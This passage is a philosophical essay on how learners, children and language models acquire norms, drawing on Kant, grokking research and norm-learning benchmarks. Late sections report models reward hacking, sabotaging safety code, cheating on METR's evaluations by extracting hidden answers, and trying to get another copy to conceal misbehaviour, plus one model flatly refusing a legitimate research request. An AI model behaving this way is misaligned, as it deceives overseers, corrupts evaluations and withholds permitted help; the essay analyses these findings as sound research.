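The 2021 paper reports tests in five areas. The program solved 97.3 per cent of 256 tasks with rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and 90 per cent of 20 tasks in which some objects hid others. It solved 85 per cent of 20 tasks that combined different kinds of sensor and 73.3 per cent of 30 rhythms and simple tunes. On 30 sequence puzzles like those in intelligence tests it scored 76.7 per cent, which the paper describes as human-level. It clearly outperformed the neural networks it was compared with, which are programs in which training gradually adjusts many numerical connections, or weights. Evans says the program could learn from very little data because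 of the unity conditions, which he calls a "strong inductive bias".

These good results show that Kant's conditions, published in 1781, are precise enough to guide the design of a working program. But the problems were small and tidy. The rival networks had to learn each task from the same few readings, so the comparison does not show what a network could do after long and varied training. Evans also wants to know what *any* physical system must do to have experience, and a program that succeeds by meeting Kant's conditions does not show that systems that don't meet them would fail.

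### General faculties without innate concepts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes the empiricist side. *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning* (Buckner, 2023) argues that people have misunderstood what empiricists claim. Locke and Hume denied that people have innate *ideas*, but they freely assumed innate faculties such as memory and imagination. Even the strictest behaviourists, as the philosopher W. V. Quine remarked, relied heavily on innate mechanisms, since conditioning can't begin without reflexes, senses and needs. Hardly anyone has held the view that the psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, describes as empiricism, which is that the mind starts with no innate knowledge, no innate way of representing things and a bare minimum of learning procedures.

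Buckner thinks the real dispute is over how specialised the innate equipment is. A mechanism in a frog that responds only to flies, and only by moving the tongue, is highly specialised, or *domain-specific*. A memory that can store any experience is *domain-general*. Nativists think the mind needs many specialised concepts or learning systems for things like number, tools, kinship or norms. Buckner thinks general ones are enough. He replaces Hume's principle that simple ideas copy impressions with the principle that simple concepts come from "systematic, domain-general transformations" of impressions. He calls his position the DoGMA, for domain-general modular architecture. It rules out innate concepts, and he recommends building machines from several networks that perform functions such as perception, memory, attention and imagination. The *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning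 to Rational Machines* (2025) notes that the proposal draws on medieval as well as early modern philosophy.

Buckner's best illustration is a network design for recognising images. The network applies the same small detectors at every position in the picture, so it can use what it learns about cats in one corner everywhere else. Marcus counts this as innate knowledge and points out that Yann LeCun, one of the design's inventors, had called it a priori knowledge of the task. Buckner replies that the design contains no concept of a cat or of space. It helps with any data that has the same sort of pattern, including non-spatial data, and it contains far less than the geometry that Descartes and Leibniz thought innate. He is less comfortable with AlphaZero, whose makers adjusted some parts of the network to the board game Go before training.

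Buckner contrasts his approach with Evans's, which he describes as supplying a machine with at least six formal axioms taken from Kant. He wants to settle the matter by building both kinds of system and seeing which perform best or most resemble people. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025) separates his book's claim that suitably trained networks can explain many human and animal faculties from its claim that such networks fit what the historical empiricists said about the mind. Only the first bears on what learners need. Buckner admits that present networks are "at best, slivers of rational agents". They can still show that a certain kind of knowledge *can* come from a certain kind of experience without innate concepts. Whether people acquire it that way depends on how closely the network resembles the brain in the relevant respects.

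### Learning to add from part of the table

Some arithmetic experiments closely resemble the bookkeeper's situation. In modular addition, numbers go round like the hours on a clock, so with twelve hours 9 + 5 = 2. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on part of the table for operations like this, using 97 numbers instead of twelve, and tested them on the rest. One network, trained on half of the division table, got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but took almost a million steps to do equally well on the other half.

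In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues traced how a network moved from memorising examples to using a general method. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers drawn from a set of 113. The network first memorised these examples, then slowly developed a second method, which treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds by combining the angles. This method works for all the sums, including those left out of training. Once it was in place, further training removed what the network had memorised.

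By the time the network had memorised its examples, feedback had almost nothing left to correct, because memorising and adding give the same answers on the training sums. The network switched to adding because of *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that keeps pushing the network's weights towards zero. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than adding does. So a bias that isn't specific to arithmetic led the network to addition rather than to any of the vast number of other ways of filling in the table.

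Later work complicates this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's design can make it learn a different procedure that gives the same answers. Lucas Prieto and colleagues showed in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that correcting a rounding problem in training lets networks make the jump without weight decay, so other biases can also produce it. And in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that some language models trained on ordinary text also represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them in a similar way.

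These experiments support Buckner. The networks started with no concept of addition, and a general preference for one kind of solution was enough. But they learned the rule the experimenters wanted because it fitted that preference, and not every rule would. Suppose the experimenters had wanted a table with 5 in one of the untrained squares, where addition gives 40. The training examples would have been identical, so the networks would still have answered 40, wrongly.

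### Seeing a norm in a single action

Children have a bias about norms in particular. Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello studied three-year-olds in *Young Children Attribute Normativity to Novel Actions without Pedagogy or Normative Language* (2011). An adult performed an action the children had never seen, without saying that it should be done that way. The experimenters varied whether the adult appeared to be teaching, and whether she treated the action as familiar or as something she was making up on the spot. A puppet then did something different, and the experimenters checked whether the children protested, for example by telling the puppet that it was doing it wrong. The children protested more when the adult had treated the action as familiar, whether or not she had appeared to be teaching.

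*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), a follow-up by Schmidt, Lucas Butler and colleagues, removed even that cue. The adult gave no sign, in words or behaviour, that any norm applied. Three-year-olds who saw the action once still objected when someone else did not do it the same way.

Nobody had rewarded or scolded anyone for these actions, so the children cannot have learned these particular norms from sanctions. They were also not simply objecting to whatever differed from what they had seen, because in the first study they protested less when the adult seemed to be improvising. But by the age of three, children have heard many corrections about other things, and they may have learned from these that when an adult does something on purpose, there is usually a right way to do it. This would be an overhypothesis like the one Ayars and Nichols proposed for moral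 rules, and the bias would then come from earlier feedback.

Evidence from other cultures does not settle the question. In *Children across Societies Enforce Conventional Norms but in Culturally Variable Ways* (2022), Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. The children learned the rules of a sorting game and then watched another child play. In every society, they intervened more often when the other child appeared to break the rules than when the child followed them, though how often and how they intervened varied. An inborn tendency would explain what the societies have in common, but so would the fact that adults everywhere correct children. Evidence on whether infants who have received very little correction show the same bias would be more useful.

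### Is there a bias that every learner needs?

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner that generalises has some bias. Kant claims that all judging creatures share one particular structure. The theorems don't imply Kant's claim, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Elliott Sober accuses Hume of a similar mistake. Hume thought that all reasoning from experience rests on one assumption, that nature is uniform, but each piece of reasoning may rest on its own assumption. The arithmetic experiments also suggest that learners don't all need the same structure, since networks with different designs and training reached the same sums.

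Kant's structure also has a different status from a bias. Laiho and Arstila (2026), in *More than roots*, compare it with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its picture of the world. On this theory, the brain's most general expectations, called hyperpriors, shape everything a person perceives, and some writers have likened them to Kant's forms of space and time. Laiho and Arstila think the comparison fails here, because hyperpriors come from experience and could be changed by further experience, whereas Kant thought there could be no experience without space and time. He also did not think the forms were innate ideas, and he rejected the view that the categories are implanted in us because it would explain only why people cannot help thinking as they do.

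A Kantian can add that the theorems take correctness for granted. They define an error as a mismatch between a learner's answer and the true label, so they assume that the woman's expectation about the bright bowl can be true or false. Her bias explains only why she expects to like it. To support Kant, one would have to show that a creature without concepts such as *cause* and *lasting object* could respond to the bowl but could not be mistaken about it. None of the experiments tests this. Even if the three-year-olds turned out to be born with their bias, it would explain why they object to the puppet but would not make them right, since no norm applied to what the puppet did.

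## Experiments on whether trained models acquire norms

The three-year-olds who objected to the puppet had seen an adult perform the action only once. Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models can also learn a norm that nobody has stated. The huge amount of text used to train these models already describes most of the norms people care about, so a model that follows one of these norms may only be repeating its training text. To rule this out, the researchers invent norms that are unlikely to appear in that text.

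### A newcomer in the café

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a simulated café with five to nine other characters, who wear orange, green or blue shirts. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Everyone in the café is also subject to one of 50 arbitrary norms, which the newcomer has to work out. One norm requires people to leave by the left door, another lets them move only on even-numbered turns, and others prescribe a zigzag queue or assign seats by shirt colour. Anyone can break the norm, but a red X then marks them for one turn.

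The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm from what the others do and from the red marks. If the newcomer is a language model, it writes down its current guess at each step. The researchers then freeze its last guess and test it in new games, some in the same café and some in other places such as a bank or a library. They design each test so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. A game counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

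| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new places | Goals reached, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm (25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Four smaller models scored at most 4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering it. Scores fell only slightly in new places, which suggests that the stronger models had learned something more general than a safe path through one café.

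The human figure uses only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. The researchers wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, and the figure shows that they could, but it doesn't show how the average person would compare with Claude Opus 5.

The models' written guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others behave correctly. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of someone from another group. It saw other characters make 173 such moves without a penalty over 56 steps, but kept this guess until it received a red X itself. In the kitchen example, the child treated the absence of scoldings for leaving a mess as evidence about the rule, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did not use the absence of penalties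 in this way.

The set-up may explain part of this weakness. The model was told in text about its own penalties, and its memory kept a note of them, but it had to spot the red marks on other characters in a picture. Most people who played the game said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

Li and colleagues also split the models' final guesses into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of any model, yet 43 per cent of the rules in its guesses were spurious, meaning that they were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several no-go areas that nobody enforced. Someone who believes the true rule and three spurious ones may comply as well as someone who believes only the true rule, so the score alone cannot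 distinguish them.

### Learning to stand still

Li and colleagues, who include Hadfield, use "normative competence" in Hadfield's narrower sense, which concerns responding to sanctions. The baker who gives full weight because cheating drives customers away would do well in NormGym, since each goal earns 10 points and each violation loses 20, which gives a character that cares only about points every reason to comply.

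To see what rewards and penalties alone can teach, the researchers trained simple networks from scratch, one for each norm, for a million steps. These networks are model-free, so they store only the values of actions. When violations and collisions carried no penalty, the two designs reached 100 and 98.3 per cent of their goals in the café. With penalties, they reached only 10.7 and 16.0 per cent, and their joint success was 8.0 and 12.7 per cent.

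The networks now spent about 55 per cent of their steps waiting, and in roughly a fifth of the games they did nothing else. A network that waits through an entire test game loses 10 points, half the penalty for one violation. Many of the networks seem to have learned to avoid penalties without learning what caused them. This result counts against reward as a way to teach norms, although the networks were small and the researchers trained each design only once per norm.

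They also gave a small language model extra training on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Different versions practised choosing permitted moves, judging whether another character's move broke the norm, or both. Practice at judging raised accuracy on that task from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent for norms the model had not practised, where guessing would give 50. But in the café, the untrained model and the version trained only to judge both failed all 51 games, three for each of the 17 norms. The best version, trained on both exercises, succeeded in seven, or 13.7 per cent, and even it hardly ever revised its guesses after watching others.

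### Copying the norm along with everything else

A second study tests whether models can distinguish a community's norms from its members' personal habits. It is not fully independent of NormGym, because it also defines competence by sanctions and shares two authors, Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small language model joins two other models in answering difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or writing the invented word "velmish" instead of "a". Otherwise they answer "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more as the 50 questions go on. Learning the norm benefits the newcomer because the others' reasoning helps it answer correctly.

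A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten discussions almost never learned. The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- *Direct edit* rewrites the message to match the communication patterns in past conversations.
- *Infer and edit* first writes down what the norm seems to be, then applies it.
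- *Contrastive* compares messages that the others accepted with messages that they refused to answer.
- *Theory of mind* keeps a record of what each of the other models seems to believe about the norm.

The modules helped, but very unevenly. Direct edit did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer and edit reached 63 per cent with the model Gemma 4 31B, but 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. With the same module and model, messages began with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6 per cent of the time. A learner that had grasped the rule "begin with this made-up word" should do about equally well with both.

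Because memory alone failed, Wynn and colleagues conclude that normative competence requires a *structural prior*, a built-in assumption about how to turn what the learner was going to say into something the community accepts. The experiment does not show that every judging creature needs this inductive bias, which is what Kant claimed about his categories.

I also doubt that the experiment shows as much about built-in structure as the paper claims. The newcomer with memory alone was told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. Its instructions never mentioned a norm. The modules came with instructions to match past conversations or look for a hidden rule, so they added information as well as structure. A fairer comparison would tell the newcomer with memory alone that a norm exists. Every language model in NormGym had to write down a guess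 about the norm, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in over half its games without a separate module. The tasks are too different for this to settle the matter, but telling a capable model to look for a norm may account for much of the modules' advantage.

The researchers then gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but some members also used stars and the words "side" and "velmish". The theory-of-mind module inferred that every message had to contain all four. Generally, the setups that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. The modules that tracked sanctions copied somewhat fewer, but still many.

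Finally, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave members habits such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for anything else. A selective learner would drop the sonnet and keep the norm. But both exam accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every setup, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying and ran out of room. They contrast this with preschool children, who in earlier experiments copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

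Direct edit is weak evidence for this conclusion because it was instructed to match the patterns in past conversations, which include members' habits. The contrastive module's copying is stronger evidence because that module was instructed to find the minimal rule that explained which messages got an answer.

A stronger model did better in a similar test. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an unenforced habit, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six norms but did worse on the two that forbade using a particular door. In one of these, it interpreted the pauses as people queueing and giving way to one another. Confusing habits with norms may therefore be partly a weakness of smaller models, but the test with GPT-5.6 Sol was also easier because it used only norms it had already mastered.

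### Quaddition as an engineering problem

If a model passes a test on new cases, Kripke's sceptic can reply that the test has only lengthened the model's finite record. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) accept this in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* and conclude that a good score on unseen examples is not enough to show that a model has learned a rule. They propose testing whether the model can state a rule in general form and keep applying it as cases become less familiar.

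One test uses school arithmetic. A woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to replace the numbers with letters, write the formula (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula to solve a problem with the same structure about something else, such as a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. When two versions of the open model Qwen3 solved 214 of these matching problems directly, the larger scored 91.6 per cent and the smaller 90.2. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger scored 86.9 per cent but the smaller scored 72.0.

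With much larger quantities, these scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 per cent. The larger model had written the correct formula for 191 of the problems, and it got 181 of these right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the larger ones. It could state the rule and still fail to apply it, rather like the physician in Kant's example who knows pathology but misjudges the patient.

In another test, the researchers gave models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. The larger Qwen3 gave answers that conformed to the rule for addition in 90 of 100 five-digit sums, but it carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. This is some evidence that the model was not following the rule it had been given, although a person who added the numbers in her head and then made mistakes in the written steps would leave the same record.

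As the numbers grew to 35 digits, its accuracy fell from 90 to 39 per cent. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that has mastered a rule should get worse gradually as its memory or precision gives out, and should not collapse. But small slips also add up. Someone who gets 90 per cent of five-digit sums right, and is equally likely to slip on every digit, would get

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

or about 48 per cent, of 35-digit sums right. The larger Qwen3 is not far below this. Llama 3.1 70B, which began at 82 per cent, should by the same reasoning still get about a quarter of the longest sums right, and it got none. Carelessness could explain most of the decline in the first model but not in the second.

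Accuracy collapsed most clearly in training experiments. A small model trained to add numbers of up to six digits got 94.7 per cent of sums of that size right, but 15.9 per cent when the numbers were one or two digits longer and none when they were three or four digits longer. The networks that learned to add from part of a table were tested only on numbers from the range they had trained on, so they never faced this difficulty.

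Another small model, trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits, got every longer sum wrong until the researchers marked which column each digit belonged to. It then got 72.9 per cent of sums right at one or two extra digits and 34.2 per cent at three or four. The marks line up the columns but don't show how to carry, so the model still had to learn that from its examples. As with the networks that learned modular addition, a bias that did not contain the rule had a large effect on how the model generalised beyond its training examples.

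None of these scores resolves Kripke's sceptical problem, because the researchers chose addition as the standard and marked the models against it. Their tests can show that a model does not reliably generalize from its training as an adder would, but a model that passed them all might still diverge from addition on a longer sum.

### Noticing reasons, and rules that deserve breaking

NormGym's norms are arbitrary, so a newcomer never has a moral reason to disobey them. The philosopher Seth Lazar is interested in cases where a newcomer might have one. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, which is close to the wider sense of the term. He separates *analytical* competence, knowing which reasons support which actions, from *practical* competence, being disposed to act accordingly. His group has so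 far worked mostly on analytical competence.

Lazar thinks current models are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". As evidence, he invites readers to try a hard moral problem on one of the best models, and points out how well such models decide which user requests to refuse. This is a reasonable basis for taking the question seriously, but it doesn't replace a controlled comparison.

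His group tries to provide more systematic tests. MINT Research Lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action* explains that these check whether a model notices what matters, connects reasons to features of the case, turns those reasons into a verdict, and judges consistently across cases. Whether the verdict is right is not the main test, because reasonable people disagree about verdicts. The projects cover insurance claims, military targeting and judgements of blame.

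Noticing which facts are morally relevant may be the hardest part of normative competence to test well. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov, Lazar and colleagues compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the kind of short moral story used in earlier tests. But several did significantly worse than those people when the researchers buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. Standard stories leave out much of the irrelevant detail, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model would spot the same facts in a long insurance file. The models in this study are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

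Lazar also describes work on rules that people have good reason to break. He and his colleagues argue that training models to obey rules also makes them insist that their users obey rules, even absurd or unjust ones. While preparing that research, he wanted help finding people who had asked online how to get round such rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused. Anthropic's Claude was reluctant but explained its concerns, and was reassured once he had answered them. These are only anecdotes, but they illustrate a kind of competence that NormGym cannot measure. A model that learned the café's norm perfectly and always obeyed it would get full marks even if the norm were to turn foreigners away.

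MINT Research Lab notes that it is easier to show incompetence than to prove competence. A model that overlooks an obvious injury in a case has failed, whatever the explanation, but one that mentions the injury may have recognized why it matters or may have been trained on thousands of discussions in which people mention injuries. The lab also suspects that models can state moral truths when asked and still fail to apply them when acting on their own. It plans to test this in simulations where models have to cooperate.

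### One reward, two lessons

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what models do after training, rather than what they say about moral cases. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the job the reward was for. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat makes a program report success and stop before the tests run.

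The model learned to cheat on programming tests, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing those tests. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety project like their own, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

They then repeated the training but changed the instructions slightly, telling the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated, at a rate above 99 per cent, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

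The tasks, the rewards and the cheating were the same in both cases, so by the rat's simple learning rule the two models should have learned the same thing. But the cheating that earned the reward was described differently. As with the rat and the lit lever, the first model's rewards fitted two lessons, "cheat when it pays" and "cheat on programming tests", and the model seems to have learned the broader one. The new instructions made a third lesson possible, "do what the instructions allow", which does not encourage sabotage.

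The researchers suggest that the model had already learned from text to associate cheating with other kinds of misconduct, so rewarding cheating strengthened the others too, and that permission to cheat weakened the association. If this is right, the model already classified cheating as a kind of wrongdoing before it received this feedback, and that classification affected what the reward taught it. But the model had learned the classification earlier, so the result does not favour Kant over Hume. Nor does it show that the model took cheating to be *wrong*, because an association between words for cheating and words for sabotage could produce the same pattern.

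The experiment is also limited, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where those cheats would work. Its figures therefore do not measure how often ordinary training has this effect. But the two models looked almost the same on the training tasks, and the difference appeared only when the researchers gave them other tasks, so one can infer little from behaviour on the training tasks alone.

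## Whether a trained system answers to a norm or only to its feedback

The model that learned to cheat on programming tests earned high reward, which was the only feedback it received in training. Most people would still say it did the job badly, because the job was to write code that works. Anyone who explains normative competence by learning from consequences therefore has to explain how reward and correctness can differ.

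Feedback from more people does not obviously help. Suppose "correct" means whatever brings rewards and avoids sanctions. Then a town that shuns bakers for selling to foreigners cannot be wrong to do so, as long as everyone joins in. A baker who said the whole town was mistaken would be contradicting himself.

### Greetings and deer

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in *Having Thought* (1998) that an account of objectivity fails if it cannot make sense of "everyone being consistently wrong about something". He accepted that people cannot all be wrong about greetings. If everybody in a village greeted each other by touching elbows, that would be the proper greeting there. Haugeland called such things *instituted*, because they are whatever the group takes them to be. But a cow would still be a cow if the whole village agreed to call it a deer, so everyone there could be wrong about what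 it is.

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes how Haugeland explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of skill. *Mundane skills* are abilities to recognise things and deal with them, such as telling a rook from a pawn or a deer from a cow. *Constitutive skills* are abilities to tell whether things meet the standards for their kind. A chess player uses one when she sees that a rook has moved diagonally, which the rules forbid.

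Suppose a walker sees what she takes to be a deer across a field, then goes closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only because she accepts that deer don't turn into cows. Otherwise, the animal might have been a deer at noon and a cow at five past. She sees a cow from every nearer position, and these later sightings together outweigh the first, so she concludes that she made a mistake. A whole village looking from the far side of the field could make the same mistake.

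This also helps with an old problem for dispositionalists. The walker is disposed to say "deer" of both deer and distant cows, so dispositionalists must explain why her word doesn't mean *deer or distant cow*. Haugeland can point out that she takes her two sightings to conflict. If her word had that meaning, the sightings would be consistent and she would have nothing to correct.

She must also be reluctant to give up her standard. If she decided after one odd walk that some deer turn into cows, neither sighting would count as a mistake. Haugeland therefore thinks that objectivity requires commitment to the standards. A rat that learns by the rule V + a(r − V) has no such standard. If a press brings a pellet today and none tomorrow, V rises and then falls, but the rule provides no basis for treating today's pellet as misleading.

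*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland leaves no room for mistakes in the standards. Hilary Putnam imagined people discovering that all cats had always been robots. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland has to say that there were never any cats. It seems more natural to say that there were cats, and that people were wrong about what cats were. The paper proposes that both sightings and standards should be open to correction. This seems right, but it weakens the support Haugeland gives Kant. A learner needs some standards that it won't drop at the first conflict, but it could have got them from experience and might later revise them.

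Haugeland's argument also doesn't settle whether moral norms are set by custom, as greetings are, or independent of it, as deer are. The theory of appropriateness, which bases norms on what a community encourages and discourages, fits funeral dress well. The baker's case looks different because he can point out that the town's treatment of foreigners conflicts with something else the town accepts, such as that nobody should let a hungry person starve. The walker's sightings conflicted in the same way. Someone who thinks all moral norms are set by custom will answer that the baker is only proposing a new one.

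### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure how well the language model GPT-5.6 Sol performs software tasks. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it revealed the hidden tests by putting code into its intermediate submissions.

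METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a wide interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

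So METR could not say how able the model was without first deciding what counted as doing a task. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. METR reports how much cheating it *detected*, and it may have missed some. An attempt that fooled everyone at METR would still be cheating, so "cheating" does not mean whatever METR's staff object to. Someone who equates correctness with feedback therefore cannot explain the word by counting the staff as another set of raters, whose disapproval is more feedback.

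The same distinction affects how one should read a model's good behaviour. OpenAI, which made the model, told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught these. If later models misbehaved much less, METR says, it might become *more* worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. A model that has learned a norm and a model that has learned not to get caught may receive the same feedback. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

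### Treating ratings as evidence

Naturalists can distinguish being correct from being rewarded by saying that a learner treats feedback as evidence of a standard it cannot observe directly, much as a doctor treats a thermometer reading as evidence of fever. The people who give the feedback may be wrong, just as the thermometer may be.

Suppose a machine has to find out whether an action is permitted or forbidden. Ten people rate the action independently, and each of them is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Nine approve and one disapproves. If the action is permitted, these ratings have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1. If it is forbidden, they have a probability of 0.1⁹ × 0.9. The ratings therefore favour "permitted" by

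(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁸ = 43,046,721,

or about 43 million to one. A learner that began with no preference should conclude that the action is permitted and that the person who disapproved made a mistake.

The rat's rule handles the same ratings very differently. If an approval counts as 1, a disapproval counts as 0, and the learning rate is 0.5, nine approvals raise V from 0 to 0.998, and one disapproval then lowers it to 0.499. With a lower learning rate, V would fall less, but the rule still could not treat the disapproval as an error, because V only estimates how much approval the action will bring.

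A learner that treats ratings as evidence can disagree with nearly everybody. If other evidence had already led it to favour "forbidden" by a billion to one, it should still favour "forbidden" by about 23 to 1 after these ratings. The naturalist can therefore meet Haugeland's demand, since every rater could be wrong.

The calculation depends on the raters judging independently. If the nine who approve all learned their view from one teacher and are repeating it, they should count as a single approval. That approval and the one disapproval cancel out, leaving the learner's estimate unchanged. The town's agreement about foreigners may be weak evidence for the same reason.

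### Raters who are usually wrong

The learner also assumed that the raters are usually right. Suppose instead that the action is forbidden and the raters are wrong 90 per cent of the time. Each of the nine approvals is then a mistake, with a probability of 0.9, and the one disapproval is correct, with a probability of 0.1. The ratings again have a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, as they did when the action was permitted and the raters were right 90 per cent of the time, so they do not favour either hypothesis.

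More ratings will not show a learner which actions are permitted. Suppose every permitted action were forbidden and every forbidden action permitted, and each rater's chance of being right were swapped with their chance of being wrong. Every possible set of ratings would be as probable as before. With many raters and many actions, a learner could still find out which actions belong together and which raters are careless. In the best case, it would learn everything except which of the two groups of actions is permitted, a yes-or-no question that ratings cannot settle.

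The learner might use other evidence to check its raters. If people tell it which loaves are safe, it can observe who falls ill after eating them. It has to assume that illness is a sign of bad bread, but that assumption is separate from trusting the raters, so each can be used to check the other. Moral ratings are harder to check. A baker who turns away a hungry foreigner does not fall ill, and only someone who already thinks the foreigner's hunger matters will count it as evidence that the baker did wrong.

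Trust could also have a natural origin. Children who believed the adults around them were probably more likely to survive, and the designers of a machine can build in an assumption that its raters are mostly right. This explains why learners trust their raters and, if the raters are reliable, why that trust is useful. But Kant's reply to the theory of implanted dispositions applies here too. A learner that trusts its raters only because of how it is made cannot give a reason why a learner made to distrust them is wrong.

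A Kantian can also use an argument that Davidson developed in his work on interpretation. We cannot suppose that speakers are wrong about nearly everything, because we would then have no reason to think we knew what they were talking about. If people call nine in ten forbidden actions "permitted", perhaps they use the word to mean "forbidden". The hypothesis that raters are wrong 90 per cent of the time would then be self-defeating, and we could reject it a priori.

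This argument is fairly convincing about error on that scale, but it does not rule out raters who are right about everything except foreigners. It also can't show that any particular group of raters is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, which we would have to check. So trust in the raters may be a priori in one of the three senses, as something a learner needs before ratings can be evidence of a norm. But the learner needs experience to know that this trust is well placed.

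Before the first rating, the learner also needed the idea that an action could be permitted or forbidden whatever the raters said. Whoever wrote down the two hypotheses supplied it. A naturalist may hope that creatures acquired this idea in stages, perhaps beginning with Birch's toolmakers, who could tell a bad strike from a bad stone. This would also be learning, but from a richer source than approval and disapproval.

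### What training on ratings aims at

Companies that make language models also train them on human ratings, though the method differs from the calculation above. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) describes the usual stages. People rank several answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, learns from these rankings to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much.

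If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

When 90 per cent of people prefer the first answer, the best value of *d* is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. One person's odd choice will hardly change this, so the reward model treats it as noise, much as the learner did with the single disapproval. But the score still estimates only what people prefer. If nine people in ten prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the false answer should score about 2.2 points more, and training will favour it. The method can therefore tell people's general preference apart from a single rating, but not from what is correct. With well-informed and careful raters, this may seldom matter.

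### Inside or outside the practice

Brandom's scorekeepers hold one another responsible for what they say. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models take no part in this practice, although they produce sentences that people use in it. In his view, people decide whether an output is correct, answer for it, and give it whatever standing it has. He thinks more powerful models would not change this, but would make forgetting it more dangerous.

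Fenoglio discusses evidence that seems to count against him. After researchers fine-tuned models to behave in a certain way, the models could describe this tendency when asked. Models also have a limited and very unreliable ability to report concepts that a researcher has inserted into their processing. Fenoglio replies that a system can report its own states accurately without being answerable for the report. His criterion is "not behavioral but positional". To make a commitment, a speaker must have a place in a practice where others can challenge her and she bears the consequences if they withdraw her entitlement. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a place.

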